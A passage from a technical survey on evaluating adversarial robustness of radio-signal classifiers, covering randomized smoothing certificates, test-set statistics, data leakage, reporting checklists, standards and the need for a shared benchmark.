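where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of a normal distribution. A perturbation δ shifts the centre of the noise by ‖δ‖₂. In the worst case, the region in which f gives the top label ends at a flat boundary at right angles to δ, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from the signal. The shift then lowers the label's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than R. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this L2 guarantee is tight, so the formula cannot give a larger radius without more information about f.

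With noise of standard deviation 0.1 per component and a top-class probability of at least 0.99, the certified radius is about 0.23, since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. A signal of 128 complex samples with unit mean power has a norm of 11.3, so this radius corresponds to a PSR of −34 dB. The added noise is much stronger, at 17 dB below the signal. Certifying −14 dB with the same probability would require noise with ten times the amplitude. That noise would have twice the signal's power, and f would still have to be right 99% of the time.

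Longer signals make the certified PSR worse. With the same noise and probability, 1,024 samples give −43 dB, because the signal's norm grows with its length but the radius does not. In *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) found this effect in recordings scaled to equal average power. With σ = 0.0025, the median radius was 0.008 for both one-second spoken commands and five-second environmental sounds, but relative to the signal it was −84 dB for the commands and −91 dB for the sounds. This 7 dB difference matches the change expected from a fivefold increase in length.

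The radii are identical because the number of noisy copies limited them. The evaluator can't know p exactly, so they estimate a lower confidence bound from n noisy copies. Even if all n copies get the same prediction, the bound is only α^(1/n), where α is the permitted probability of error. Park and colleagues used 10,000 copies and α = 0.001, which limits the bound to 0.9993 and the radius to 3.2σ. Their median radius equalled this limit at every noise level. Using 100,000 copies would raise the limit to 3.8σ, a gain of only 1.5 dB.

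Certifying p ≥ 0.99 at the same α takes at least 688 copies that all agree. Kim and colleagues used 20 copies of each attacked signal. In one of their examples, 14 votes went to 64-QAM, the correct label, and 6 to 16-QAM, so the classifier abstained. In another, all 20 votes were correct, and they called the defence certified with 95% confidence. Their test checks only that the most common label did not win by chance. It does not give a radius, and a 95% bound from 20 unanimous votes would support a radius of only 1.1σ.

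The certificate covers perturbations at the point where the noise is added. Park and colleagues point out that adding noise to a spectrogram certifies robustness to changes in the spectrogram, not in the waveform. In radio, adding noise to the I/Q samples at the model input certifies robustness to perturbations there, whatever the attacker knows about the channel. To apply the result to a remote transmitter, the evaluator still needs to know the largest perturbation power that can reach the receiver.

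*Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) describes these guarantees as covering additive perturbations. A small timing error or frequency offset leaves the modulation unchanged but can move the samples much further than R, beyond what the certificate covers.

### Filtered Randomized Smoothing for AMC

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2024) added a low-pass filter to this method in *Filtered Randomized Smoothing*. They had observed that most clean signals in RadioML 2016.10a concentrate their power at low frequencies, while FGSM and PGD perturbations spread theirs more widely. On average over the 11 modulations, the filter weakened clean signals by 1.9 dB and perturbations by 2.5 dB. It did harm for AM-SSB, where it weakened the signal by 9.8 dB and the perturbation by only 3.0 dB.

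If the receiver adds the noise before filtering, the filter becomes part of f and the usual radius R applies. If it filters first, the radius becomes R/L, where L is the largest factor by which the filter can increase the distance between two signals. For a linear filter, L is its highest gain at any frequency. A low-pass filter with a gain of 1 at low frequencies therefore leaves the guaranteed radius unchanged. It also protects against larger perturbations at the frequencies it blocks, but a single radius cannot show this.

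With VT-CNN2 as the classifier, the defence raised accuracy by an average of 19.37% under FGSM and 18.21% under PGD. These gains were measured against specific attacks and are not certified. Zhang and colleagues do not state that they computed the attacks through the filter and the noise, so an adaptive attack might reduce the gains. They also credit training on filtered signals alone with a gain of about 20%, so it is unclear how much the smoothing added.

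The certified results are harder to interpret. They were computed with 10,000 noisy copies, α = 0.001 and σ = 0.001, and the paper gives 0.01 and 0.02 as examples of the radii counted. If 0.001 is the standard deviation, as in the paper's theorem, no radius can exceed 0.0032. But the paper also describes 0.001 as the variance, which would make the standard deviation 0.032 and the limit 0.10, consistent with the examples. The two limits differ by 30 dB. The text also says that smoothing without the filter consistently outperformed the other models in the certified comparison, but the conclusion attributes higher certified accuracy to the filtered version.

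### Bracketing the true accuracy

Certified accuracy at budget r is the share of all test signals that g labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Abstentions count as errors. The true robust accuracy of g lies between this figure and its accuracy under attack, apart from the small probability of error in each certificate. Both figures must refer to the same smoothed system, signals, norm and budget.

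These invented results are for signals of 128 samples with unit power, σ = 0.1, 10,000 noisy copies and α = 0.001:

| PSR | −40 dB | −34 dB | −28 dB | −22 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under the best attack | 86% | 80% | 66% | 40% |
| Certified accuracy | 74% | 58% | 0% | 0% |
| Undecided signals | 12% | 22% | 66% | 40% |

At −34 dB, the system is proven robust on 58% of signals and fails on 20%, so its true robust accuracy is between 58% and 80%. A stronger attack that averages over the random noise might fool the system on some of the remaining 22%, and using more noisy copies might certify others. The gap is much wider at −28 dB, but it can't be used to judge the attack there, because 10,000 copies cannot certify anything beyond −31 dB.

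A wide gap can therefore come from a weak attack, too few noisy copies, or a certificate that is conservative because it must hold for the worst possible f. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports both accuracy under attack and certified accuracy for a network intrusion detector. Accuracy under attack was higher in every comparison, by up to 30 percentage points. The paper takes the large gap as a sign that its certificate, computed from 200 noisy copies, was conservative. But other features of the evaluation could also explain part of the gap. The attacks were transfer attacks, which may have been weak, and they used an L-infinity budget while the certificate used L2. Accuracy under attack was also measured only on inputs that the system classified correctly without an attack, while certified accuracy was measured on all inputs.

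Evaluators sometimes certify a model at several noise levels σ. Each σ defines a different classifier, so a curve that takes the best certificate at each budget would not describe any single receiver. Each noise level needs its own pair of curves.

An attack curve and a certified curve together can also settle comparisons between defences that attack curves alone cannot. Scionis and colleagues suggest rejecting a new defence early if its curve after 4,000 queries is already below an older defence's curve after 12,000, since more queries can only lower the new one. This saves computation, but the older defence's curve is also only an upper bound, which a better attack might lower. If, at a given budget and on the same signals, the older defence's certified accuracy is above the new one's accuracy under attack, no future attack can reverse their order there unless some certificates are wrong.

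## Test signals, success rates and statistical uncertainty

A model's robustness curve depends on the test signals as well as the attack. Other signals from the same dataset can give a different curve for the same model and attack.

### The two RadioML datasets

Most AMC evaluations take their signals from two public datasets. This summary combines the descriptions by Owfi and colleagues and by Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robust ViT-based Automatic Modulation Recognition in Practical Deep Learning-based Wireless Systems*:

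| | RadioML 2016.10a | RadioML 2018.01a |
|---|---|---|
| Signal length | 128 I/Q pairs | 1,024 I/Q pairs |
| Modulations | 11 | 24 |
| SNR labels, in steps of 2 dB | −20 to 18 dB | −20 to 30 dB |
| Signals per modulation and SNR | 1,000 | 4,096 |
| Total signals | 220,000 | 2,555,904 |
| Origin | Simulated in GNU Radio | Sources disagree |

Li and colleagues report that the 2016 dataset's SNR range ends at 10 dB, but that range would give only 176,000 signals. A range up to 18 dB matches the dataset's total. The dataset's SNR labels are also wrong, as explained earlier.

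Li and colleagues say that a software-defined radio transmitted the 2018 dataset's signals indoors at 900 MHz, while Owfi and colleagues refer to the dataset's "channel simulation". Even if every signal was sent over the air, a single indoor setup would provide little evidence about other channels.

### Which signals to attack

The published models that Li and colleagues compare classify between 56% and 64% of the 2016 signals correctly. Noise probably explains much of the error, though Li and colleagues blame faulty signals in the dataset. For example, a model that scores 90% on the half labelled 0 dB or above and 30% on the rest averages 60%. An evaluator who attacks only signals labelled 10 dB therefore starts from a much higher accuracy than one who uses the full range.

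Leaving out modulations also changes the average accuracy. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed neural rejection for VT-CNN2, tabulated only the modulations with more than 40% clean accuracy, because most signals of the other types were misclassified before any attack. This excluded 16-QAM and wideband FM, leaving nine of the eleven modulations. The undefended network averaged 42.7% accuracy over those nine at a PNR of −10 dB. If its accuracy on each of the missing two was between 0 and 40%, the average over all eleven would be between 35% and 42%.

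Owfi and colleagues kept only the seven modulations they found in both RadioML datasets. This makes the task easier, because the model no longer has to distinguish 64-QAM from 128-QAM or 256-QAM. Random guessing among seven equally common classes is right 14% of the time, compared with 4% among 24.

Evaluators can also select signals by whether the model classifies them correctly. Zhang and colleagues drew 1,000 test signals at 10 dB and divided them into set I, which the system classified correctly without an attack, and set II, which it misclassified. They attacked each set separately. Because the system made no errors on set I without an attack, the errors it makes there under attack show the damage the attack does.

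However, they divided the signals separately for each system, so the curves for the defended and undefended systems describe different signals. Suppose system A classifies 800 of 1,000 signals correctly without an attack and still classifies 400 of them correctly under attack, while for system B these numbers are 500 and 300. B retains 60% of its set I and A retains 50%, but A classifies more signals correctly under attack. Testing both systems on all 1,000 signals avoids this problem. To isolate the attack's effect, an evaluator can also test both systems on the signals that both classify correctly without an attack.

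Set II needs careful interpretation when a system can reject signals. If the system already accepts a clean signal with the wrong label, the attacker has no reason to change it. But if an attack perturbs the signal anyway and causes the system to reject it, Zhang and colleagues' scoring rule counts this as a success for the system.

### The two attack success rates

Suppose a model has a clean accuracy of 80% and a robust accuracy of 40%. An attack success rate can describe this result in two ways:

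- Over all signals, the rate is 100% − 40% = 60%.
- Over the signals that the model first classified correctly, it is (80% − 40%) / 80% = 50%.

The first rate includes the 20% of signals that the model misclassified without an attack. Robust accuracy equals 100% minus the first rate, or the clean accuracy multiplied by one minus the second rate.

In their December 2025 fingerprinting paper, Ma and colleagues calculate the attack success rate over all signals, including those misclassified before the attack. Counting only the signals first classified correctly would hardly change the result, because clean accuracy was 97.6%. At a PSR of −30 dB, accuracy fell to 5.2%, which gives a success rate of 94.8% over all signals and 94.7% over those first classified correctly. For a model with 55% clean accuracy, the all-signals formula gives a success rate of 45% before any attack.

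Their formula for targeted attacks has a similar problem because it counts as a success every packet that the network assigns to the target device, including packets that device sent. With ten equally represented devices, an attacker who does nothing scores about 10%. At −30 dB, the network assigned 21.3% of packets to the target. If all the target's own packets were among them, the attack succeeded on only about 13% of packets from the other nine devices.

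Universal attacks in the same study levelled off at a success rate of 90%. At high power, the network assigned every packet to one device, so it was still correct for the tenth of packets that came from that device. By the same reasoning, such an attack would level off at 75% with four equally represented devices and at about 96% with 24 modulations.

### Clean accuracy and relative gains

Papers should report robust accuracy together with the clean accuracy of the same system on the same signals. For example, a fingerprinting network that gives the same answer for every packet has 25% robust accuracy on four equally common radios, and no attack can lower it. Its clean accuracy is also 25%, which shows that the network is no better than guessing.

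Owfi and colleagues trained their models on the 2016 dataset and tested them on attacked signals from the 2018 dataset. Their best model had an error rate of 39.1% after adapting to ten labelled signals per modulation. They give no error rate for clean 2018 signals, so readers cannot tell how many of these errors came from the attack and how many from the change of dataset.

Li and colleagues' over-the-air test has the same gap. They adversarially trained a transformer, a network that uses attention to relate different parts of a signal, and transmitted perturbations from a separate radio. These are their outdoor results:

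| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model, no attack | 92.57% |
| Original model, digital attack | 5.31% |
| Adversarially trained model, digital attack | 67.51% |
| Adversarially trained model, over-the-air attack | 20.97% |

The fall from 67.51% to 20.97% could come from the attack, from differences between the new recordings and the training data, or from both. Clean accuracy on the new recordings would help separate these causes.

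Li and colleagues describe the last result as outperforming the vulnerable model by "2.95x". This is the relative gain in accuracy, (20.97 − 5.31) / 5.31. The absolute gain is 15.7 percentage points, and the defended model still misclassifies 79% of the signals. One accuracy was measured under an over-the-air attack and the other under a digital one, so the gain does not measure the effect of the defence alone.

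A relative gain can look large because the starting accuracy is low. Tripling robust accuracy from 2% to 6% protects 4 more signals in every 100, while a 50% increase from 40% to 60% protects 20 more.

Reporting both the starting and final accuracies lets readers check the arithmetic. Li and colleagues write that the accuracy of a convolutional network fell by 80.87% in outdoor tests, from 87.57% to 9.67%. The actual fall is 77.9 percentage points, a relative fall of 89%. Their transformer's accuracy fell by 80.87 points, from 92.57% to 11.70%, so they probably took the figure from the wrong column.

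### How much the figure could change with other signals

If a model classifies a share p of n independent test signals correctly under attack, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

A robust accuracy of 40% measured on 1,000 signals has a 95% confidence interval of ±3 points. If the signals are spread evenly over 24 modulations, each modulation has only about 42, and the interval for a modulation with 40% accuracy widens to ±15 points. Narrowing it to ±5 points for every modulation requires about 370 signals of each, or almost 8,900 in total. RadioML 2018.01a contains enough signals, but running strong attacks on 8,900 of them takes time.

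Ma and colleagues' results show why the number of signals matters. They report a PGD success rate of 96.2% at −54 dB, but the 5.2% accuracy at −30 dB implies a success rate of only 94.8%, even though a larger budget should not lower it. This gap of 1.4 points could easily be chance if each test used 1,000 different packets, but with 10,000 in each it would point to an error or to a difference between the tests.

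Gopalakrishnan and Hailes set aside a tenth of each Wi-Fi dataset for testing. The laboratory test sets therefore contain about 120 signals for activity recognition and 84 for identification, or six per person. A success rate of 40% on 120 signals has a margin of error of about ±9 points. The formula for this margin is unreliable for rates near 0 or 100%, where an exact binomial interval works better. For example, if an attack fails on all 84 identification signals, the formula gives 0% ± 0, but the data are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3.5%.

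The ± values in their tables are standard deviations, not confidence intervals. For example, the white-box success rate of 53.5 ± 44.6% on laboratory activity data is a mean and standard deviation across different models and budgets. The large standard deviation shows that results varied widely between these settings, but it doesn't show how precisely the success rate was estimated in any one of them.

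Signals cut from the same recording resemble each other, so they carry less information than the same number of independent signals. Suppose 1,000 signals come from 20 recordings of 50 signals each, and the outcomes within a recording have a correlation of 0.1. They then carry about as much information as 170 independent signals, and the confidence interval for the accuracy widens from ±3 to ±7 percentage points. To allow for this, an evaluator can repeatedly resample whole recordings and recalculate the accuracy each time.

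None of these intervals accounts for a weak attack. If the attack misses harmful perturbations, the test overestimates robustness, and testing more signals narrows the interval without correcting this error.

### Comparing models on the same signals

Two models tested on the same signals often succeed and fail on the same ones, which makes the difference between the models easier to measure. Suppose model A is robust on 430 of 1,000 signals and model B on 400. Treating the results as independent gives a difference of 3 ± 4.3 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

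Now suppose that only A is robust on 50 of the signals, only B is robust on 20, and the two models have the same outcome on the other 930. With b = 50, c = 20 and n = 1,000, the paired interval is

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

This gives 3 ± 1.6 points, so A is very probably more robust than B under this attack. The calculation needs the outcome for each signal, which evaluators should already have saved to compute the worst case per signal.

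This interval compares two trained networks, not two training methods, because retraining a network from different random starting weights produces a different model. If five training runs give robust accuracies of 36%, 41%, 39%, 45% and 39%, their mean is 40%, with a 95% interval of about ± 4 points. If one defence beats another by three points after one training run of each, the difference may be due to random variation between training runs, however many signals the evaluator tests.

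Zhang and colleagues averaged the results for each modulation over ten training runs because they had few signals for each one. At one SNR, 1,000 signals spread over 11 modulations is about 91 per modulation. Averaging over training runs reduces the effect of random starting weights, but it cannot make up for a small test set unless the evaluator also draws new test signals for each run.

### When test signals resemble the training data too closely

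Data leakage occurs when information about the test data reaches the model during training. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) cites a review in which Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage in at least 294 papers across 17 disciplines. In signal research, leakage commonly occurs when researchers cut a recording into short pieces and divide them randomly between training and testing. The model can then recognise features of the recording instead of learning the task.

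AlHazbi, Sciancalepore and Oligeri (2023), in *The Day-After-Tomorrow*, measured this effect in transmitter fingerprinting. They connected six identical software-defined radios, one at a time, to the same receiver by cable, which removed variation in the radio channel. In one experiment, they made 13 rounds of five-minute recordings and switched the radios off and on after each recording. A network trained on some rounds and tested on another averaged about 30% to 60% accuracy, and training on more rounds did not help. Results varied widely across 20 repetitions of each test with randomly chosen rounds.

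In the other experiment, each radio transmitted continuously for three days. The researchers divided each recording into ten parts, then trained the network on one part and tested it on another. The network misclassified about 1% of the samples, even when the two parts were recorded days apart.

AlHazbi and colleagues conclude that restarting a radio changes its fingerprint. The first experiment supports this, because the cable rules out changes in the radio channel. The 99% accuracy in the second experiment is harder to interpret, because each radio appears in only one recording and the network could have identified the recording instead of the radio. Making several recordings of each radio without switching it off would distinguish the two explanations.

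Some features of the transmitters survive a restart. AlHazbi and colleagues converted the I/Q samples into images showing how often each combination of values occurs. With five training rounds, this raised accuracy on new rounds to above 90%, compared with about 35% for raw samples.

Other fingerprinting studies found similar drops between days. In *Can You Fix My Neural Network?* (2021), a network identified one device with 100% accuracy on the training day and about 15% the next day. *Deep Complex Networks for Protocol-Agnostic Radio Frequency Device Fingerprinting in the Wild* (2019) reports 10% accuracy after training on one day and 21% after training on two. Ma and colleagues, however, achieved over 92% accuracy on days not used for training. They trained on four days of data and used a signal representation designed to remove channel effects, but their transmitters and receiver stayed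 two metres apart in an office.

In Wi-Fi activity recognition, the model can learn how particular people move. *FuseFi* (2025) reports 96.9% accuracy when the same people appear in training and testing, but 41.6% when the tested person is new. Five labelled examples of each activity from the new person raised accuracy to 91.3%. The 96.9% figure may therefore be relevant to a system that each user calibrates, but not to one that must work for new users without calibration.

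How to divide the data depends on the task. For activity recognition, the training and test sets must contain different people. For person identification and transmitter fingerprinting, both sets must contain the same people or devices, so the evaluator should separate recording sessions instead. *Differentially Private Feature Release for Wireless Sensing* (2025) keeps related Wi-Fi samples together when dividing the data, and also tests on rooms and people left out of training.

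Preprocessing can leak information even if the training and test recordings are separate, for example if the evaluator calculates the normalisation from all the data. *SoK* (2025), a review of Wi-Fi biometrics, calls leakage prevalent in the field. It repeats its own analysis with normalisation and feature selection confined to the training data, and rejects any setup in which this changes accuracy by more than one percentage point.

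Leakage between training and test data can inflate robustness figures. Suppose a fingerprinting network evaluated on a random split scores 99% on clean signals and 70% under attack, but scores only 50% on clean signals from a new session. Its robust accuracy in that session cannot exceed 50%, so the 70% is a poor guide to how it would perform in use.

Leakage may also change how hard the model is to attack. A feature shared by a whole recording, such as a constant frequency offset, may be much stronger than the faint distortions that distinguish two transmitters. A network could then resist small perturbations by relying on a feature that disappears when the radio restarts. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes' identification models scored at least 97% on clean data and resisted most attacks, but they report only the proportions of their data split. Repeating the attacks on data recorded from people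 in a new session would show whether that resistance depends on features of the original recordings.

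## What a paper should report

A reader can check a robustness claim only if the paper describes the evaluation in enough detail. Researchers and standards bodies have published guidance on what an evaluation should contain, but little of it concerns radio.

### The 2019 checklist

Carlini and colleagues based their checklist on mistakes they had seen. Each item would have exposed the flaw in several published evaluations. They sorted the items into severe flaws that can invalidate a whole claim, common pitfalls, and checks for special cases, but the table groups the main items by purpose.

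| Purpose | What the checklist asks for |
|---|---|
| Make the claim testable | The attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, with a reason for the limit on the perturbation |
| Find the worst case | Adaptive attacks on the full defence, plus gradient-free and transfer attacks |
| Show that the search worked | Convergence tests, results for each input, and a successful attack on a similar undefended model |
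| Show what the defence costs | Clean accuracy and, for systems that reject inputs, a curve showing the effect of the threshold |
| Let others repeat the test | Every attack setting, the source code, the trained model and a one-line script that runs the full defence |

A precise claim also protects the defender. If a paper claims robustness up to an L2 norm of 1.5, an attack that uses a perturbation of norm 2 doesn't refute the claim, though it may be worth knowing about. The defender may also keep something secret from the attacker, if the secret is easy to replace after a leak and the attacker can't work it out by querying the system.

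Carlini and colleagues ask authors to release their code so that others can test a defence without rebuilding it. When Athalye's group tested image defences in 2018, rebuilding them took five times as long as evaluating them. Carlini and colleagues also want authors to release the exact model they evaluated, because a retrained one may give different results.

"On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness" describes the items on its checklist as "neither necessary nor sufficient". A useless defence could satisfy all of them, and some of the strongest known defences do not satisfy them all. The first item is a warning not to follow the list mindlessly.

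Some checklist items also need adapting for radio. One suggestion is to test a defence more broadly by rotating and shifting images. The radio equivalents are errors in timing and frequency. Ftaimi and Mazri (2021) propose measuring these along with the bit error rate in *Towards Evaluating Adversarial Attacks Robustness in Wireless Communication*. In an experiment they cite, shifting attacked signals by four samples raised a classifier's accuracy by 20%, although the same kind of shift had little effect on accuracy without an attack. Testing an attack with perfect timing can therefore overstate its danger over the air.

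### Official standards

NIST, ISO and IEEE have all published or started relevant documents. As these bodies describe them, none prescribes an adversarial test for signal classifiers.

NIST AI 100-2 (2025), a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks by the stage of learning they target and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It calls for testing defences with strong adaptive attacks, but refers readers to existing guidelines for how to carry them out. Its list of common data types covers images, text, audio, video, cybersecurity data and tables. Radar images count as images, but the list has no entry for communication signals.

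The NIST taxonomy does not depend on the type of data, so radio papers can use its terms. Its definition of a white-box attacker as someone with full knowledge of the system, including any defences, would be particularly useful. By that definition, an attack that uses every weight in the classifier but ignores the denoiser in front of it is not white-box.

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have a series on neural networks, ISO/IEC 24029. Part 1, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) - Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), gives background on existing methods. Part 2 (2023) explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods, which prove that a network has a given property. The draft of Part 3 (2025) does the same for statistical methods. Voting on the draft had closed by late April 2026, and ISO lists it as still under development. All three abstracts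 refer to neural networks in general and do not mention signals.

The standards project closest to radio classification is P1900.8, *Standard for Training, Testing, and Evaluating Machine-Learned Spectrum Awareness Models*, which IEEE authorised in March 2021. Its authorised scope includes criteria for evaluating models that detect, classify or identify radio signals. The working group now describes a narrower goal, which is a shared vocabulary and metadata structure for radio datasets. Neither description mentions adversarial attacks.

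Even the narrower standard could help with robustness evaluations. If every dataset stated how its creators scaled the signals and defined the SNR, other groups could convert perturbation budgets without guessing. NIST has already submitted a radar dataset, the software that generates it and a set of baseline detectors as a use case.

### A reporting record

The record below is a synthesis of the 2019 checklist and the radio problems described in earlier sections. No standards body has adopted it.

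| Item | What to report | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and attacker position | What the system withstands, where the perturbation enters and what the attacker knows | Others can refute a claim only if they know which attacks it covers. |
| Signal scaling | Signal length, power after scaling, and whether that power includes noise | The same numerical budget can be tiny on one scale and huge on another. |
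| Budget | The norm and its limit, with the PSR and PNR of the finished perturbations | Power ratios let others apply the same budget to their own signals. |
| SNR range | Each SNR tested and how the evaluator calculated it | An average over SNRs depends on how many noisy signals the dataset contains. |
| Attacks | Loss, iterations, step size, starting points, target labels and library version | Two versions of the same attack can give very different results. |
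| Convergence | Accuracy each time the number of iterations doubles | An unfinished search makes a model look too robust. |
| Adaptive attack | How the attack handles each part of the defence, and the result of attacking the classifier alone | The difference shows how much the defence relies on an uninformed attacker. |
| Worst case per signal | The share of signals on which every attack failed | Different attacks may succeed on different signals. |
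| Curve | Accuracy at several budgets, up to one where it reaches zero | The ranking of two models can change with the budget. |
| Clean accuracy | Accuracy of the same system on the same signals without an attack | A defence may cause errors when nobody is attacking. |
| Uncertainty | Number of signals and recordings, a confidence interval and the spread over training runs | A small difference may be due to chance. |
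| Compute | Forward and backward passes per signal, hardware and running time | Readers can judge whether a failed attack had enough computation to succeed. |
| Code and perturbations | Code, trained weights, settings and the best perturbation found for each signal | Others can confirm each success without repeating the search. |

*Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, grades published work on a three-point scale for reproducibility. The top grade requires code, data and configuration files. Saved perturbations are a useful addition because they can also reveal faults in the attack software. For example, Pintor and colleagues found that AutoAttack returned the original input whenever it failed, so a transfer attack that used its output would test the second model partly on unperturbed inputs. Measuring the size of the saved perturbations would reveal this, because the failed ones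 would be zero.

### The record filled in

This example uses an invented defence, with invented results, that puts a neural-network denoiser in front of a classifier for 11 modulations.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim and attacker position | At an SNR of 10 dB and a PSR of −20 dB, the system keeps 41.0% accuracy. The attacker adds the perturbation at the model input and knows the denoiser, the classifier and all weights. |
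| Signal scaling | 128 I/Q samples. The signal has unit mean power before the generator adds noise. |
| Budget | L2 norm of 1.13, a PSR of −20 dB. The PNR is −20, −10 and 0 dB at the three SNRs. |
| SNR range | 0, 10 and 20 dB, calculated from the separate signal and noise |
| Attacks | APGD with cross-entropy from 5 random starts, and APGD with targeted DLR on all 10 wrong labels, up to 200 iterations each. Random search (5,000 queries) and a transfer attack on the surviving signals fooled no more. |
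| Convergence | 43.6%, 41.4% and 41.0% after 50, 100 and 200 iterations |
| Adaptive attack | Exact gradients through the denoiser. Attacking the classifier alone leaves 74% accuracy. |
| Worst case per signal | 902 of 2,200 signals (41.0%). The undefended classifier keeps 12%. |
| Curve | 69% at −30 dB, 41% at −20 dB, 6% at −10 dB and 0% at 0 dB. At SNRs of 0 and 20 dB, accuracy at −20 dB is 14% and 49%. |
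| Clean accuracy | 62%, 86% and 91% at the three SNRs. The undefended classifier scores 88% at 10 dB. |
| Uncertainty | ±2.1 points for the choice of test signals (95% interval). Five training runs gave 38.6% to 43.1%. |
| Compute | Up to 10,500 passes for APGD and 5,000 for random search, per signal and budget. Four hours on one GPU. |
| Code and perturbations | Code, settings, the weights of all five networks and 27 MB of perturbations |

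Entries without a stated SNR refer to 10 dB. The whole record fits on a page, and it shows that the defence lowers clean accuracy by 2 points and raises accuracy under attack by 29 points. The last doubling of the iterations fooled only nine more signals, so another doubling would probably change little. If the evaluator had attacked only the classifier, the paper would have reported 74% and overstated the defence's robust accuracy by 33 points.

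The perturbations take up little space because radio signals are short. Storing 256 four-byte numbers for each of 6,600 signals at four budgets takes 27 MB.

### A short version for a four-page letter

A letter has no room for the full table, but the essential entries fit in a paragraph of about 100 words:

> The attacker knows the denoiser and the classifier and adds a perturbation at the model input. Signals have unit mean power before noise. At an SNR of 10 dB and a PSR of −20 dB (L2 norm 1.13, PNR −10 dB), accuracy falls from 86.0% to 41.0 ± 2.1% on 2,200 test signals. A signal counts as robust only if every attack on it fails. We ran APGD through the whole system for 200 iterations, with cross-entropy (5 starts) and targeted DLR (10 labels). Increasing the iterations from 100 to 200 lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. Our repository contains the code, weights, settings, perturbations and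 full record.

If there is room for one figure, it should be the robustness curve. The rest of the record can go in the repository.

A journal article should print the whole record and add results for each attack and each modulation. If the defence has several parts, the article should also show results with each part removed. If it makes claims about over-the-air attacks, it should report the distances, the recording conditions, and the timing and frequency errors. If the system can reject signals, the article should report its rejection rates on clean and attacked signals.

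### Cost and page limits

Strong attacks take time, and some groups have little computing power. They can save time by running the slower attacks only on signals for which the faster attacks failed. If that does not save enough, they should test fewer signals instead of weakening the attack.

In the invented example, cutting the test set from 2,200 signals to 550 would reduce the computation by three quarters. The confidence interval would widen from ±2.1 to ±4.1 points, so readers could see the loss of precision. Cutting the longest APGD run from 200 iterations to 50 would reduce that run's computation by the same proportion, but would raise the reported accuracy from 41.0% to 43.6%. The confidence interval would hardly change, so readers would have no sign that the figure was too high.

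Carlini and colleagues note that an eight-page conference paper often cannot specify every detail of a defence, and they suggest treating the source code as the definitive description. A repository can disappear or change after publication, so authors should archive the version that produced their results.

### When a checklist becomes a ritual

A more serious worry is that authors will fill in the record without improving their evaluations. Pintor and colleagues wrote that researchers had mostly neglected the existing guidelines because applying them is difficult. As evidence, they cited the thirteen defences that Tramèr's group broke, all of which were published after the guidelines appeared.

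Neglect only partly explains those failures. Most of the papers did include an adaptive attack, but it was too weak, so "yes" would have been an honest answer to a checklist question about whether they had included one.

The record should include numbers because readers can check them against each other. In decibels, the PNR must equal the PSR plus the SNR. Accuracy under the worst case per signal cannot exceed accuracy under any single attack. Readers can also run the saved perturbations through the released model and count the errors. These checks catch careless reporting and some faulty attacks, but the numbers can be consistent even if the search missed a better attack. Reviewers still have to ask how they would attack the defence themselves.

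### What a shared radio benchmark would need

Even with complete records, some results would not be comparable, because papers choose different tasks. *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* tests its defence on 24 modulations from RadioML 2018.01A, all at an SNR of 10 dB. *Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers* (2026) uses its own dataset of six signal types, generated with the open-source library TorchSig. Both papers use signals of 1,024 samples, but they share only two labels, 4ASK and 16PSK. The second task also has a quarter as many classes, so a random guess is more likely to be correct.

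Image recognition has a shared benchmark, *RobustBench* (2020), which keeps a library of published models and ranks defences on a public leaderboard. Video now has one too, *VCR-Bench* (2026), which tests models, attacks and defences under one protocol, with standard preprocessing and perturbation budgets, and records running time and memory use.

No equivalent for AMC appears to have come out in 2025 or 2026. The closest radio project is the Wi-Fi sensing framework of Gopalakrishnan and Hailes, which has separate modules for data, models, attacks and defences. They built on an earlier benchmark, SenseFi, and promised to release their code once the paper was accepted. The framework does not yet test perturbations sent over the air.

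An AMC benchmark would need at least these parts:

- **Signals** from an open generator, with correct SNRs and a fixed scale, plus some real recordings.
- **Complete defended systems**, including every filter and detector, in software that can compute gradients where they exist.
- **Separate rankings** for attackers at the model input, at the transmitter and at another antenna, with a shared set of simulated channels for the last.
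- **A grid of budgets and SNRs**, with the outcome for each signal.
- **A minimum set of attacks**, and a way for anyone to submit a stronger one.

If a benchmark's attacks never change, developers can tune a defence until those attacks fail, without making it more robust. Withstanding the standard attacks should therefore only earn a defence a place on the benchmark's list. Each successful new attack would then lower its score.

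The attack benchmark of Cinà and colleagues stores the smallest perturbation found for each input, so adding a new attack does not require rerunning the old ones. A radio benchmark could do the same for a fixed public set of signals.

Developers could also tune a defence to the public signals themselves. To check for this, the organisers could test each defence on a new set of signals once a year and compare the results with those on the public set. New labelled data is easier to produce for radio than for photography, because a generator can make the signals with almost no effort. The old perturbations would not apply to the new signals, so the organisers would have to run all the attacks again.

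The choice of models will also need to change as the field does. *A Comprehensive Survey of Wireless Foundation Models for AI-Native 6G Networks* (Khan, Al Sbeihi et al., 2026) describes a move from separate networks for each task to one large pre-trained network that developers adapt to many tasks, and lists standardisation among the open challenges. If many receivers share the same pre-trained network, an attacker could use it to compute perturbations that might transfer to all of them. A benchmark could test this by attacking the shared network and measuring the damage to several systems built on it.

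## Judging published results and comparing them across studies

Few papers contain the full reporting record described in the previous section, but readers can often work out some of the missing facts from a paper's results. *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples*, for example, gives the accuracy for seven attacks, each at five strengths, and for nine settings of its defence.

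### How the JiT denoiser works

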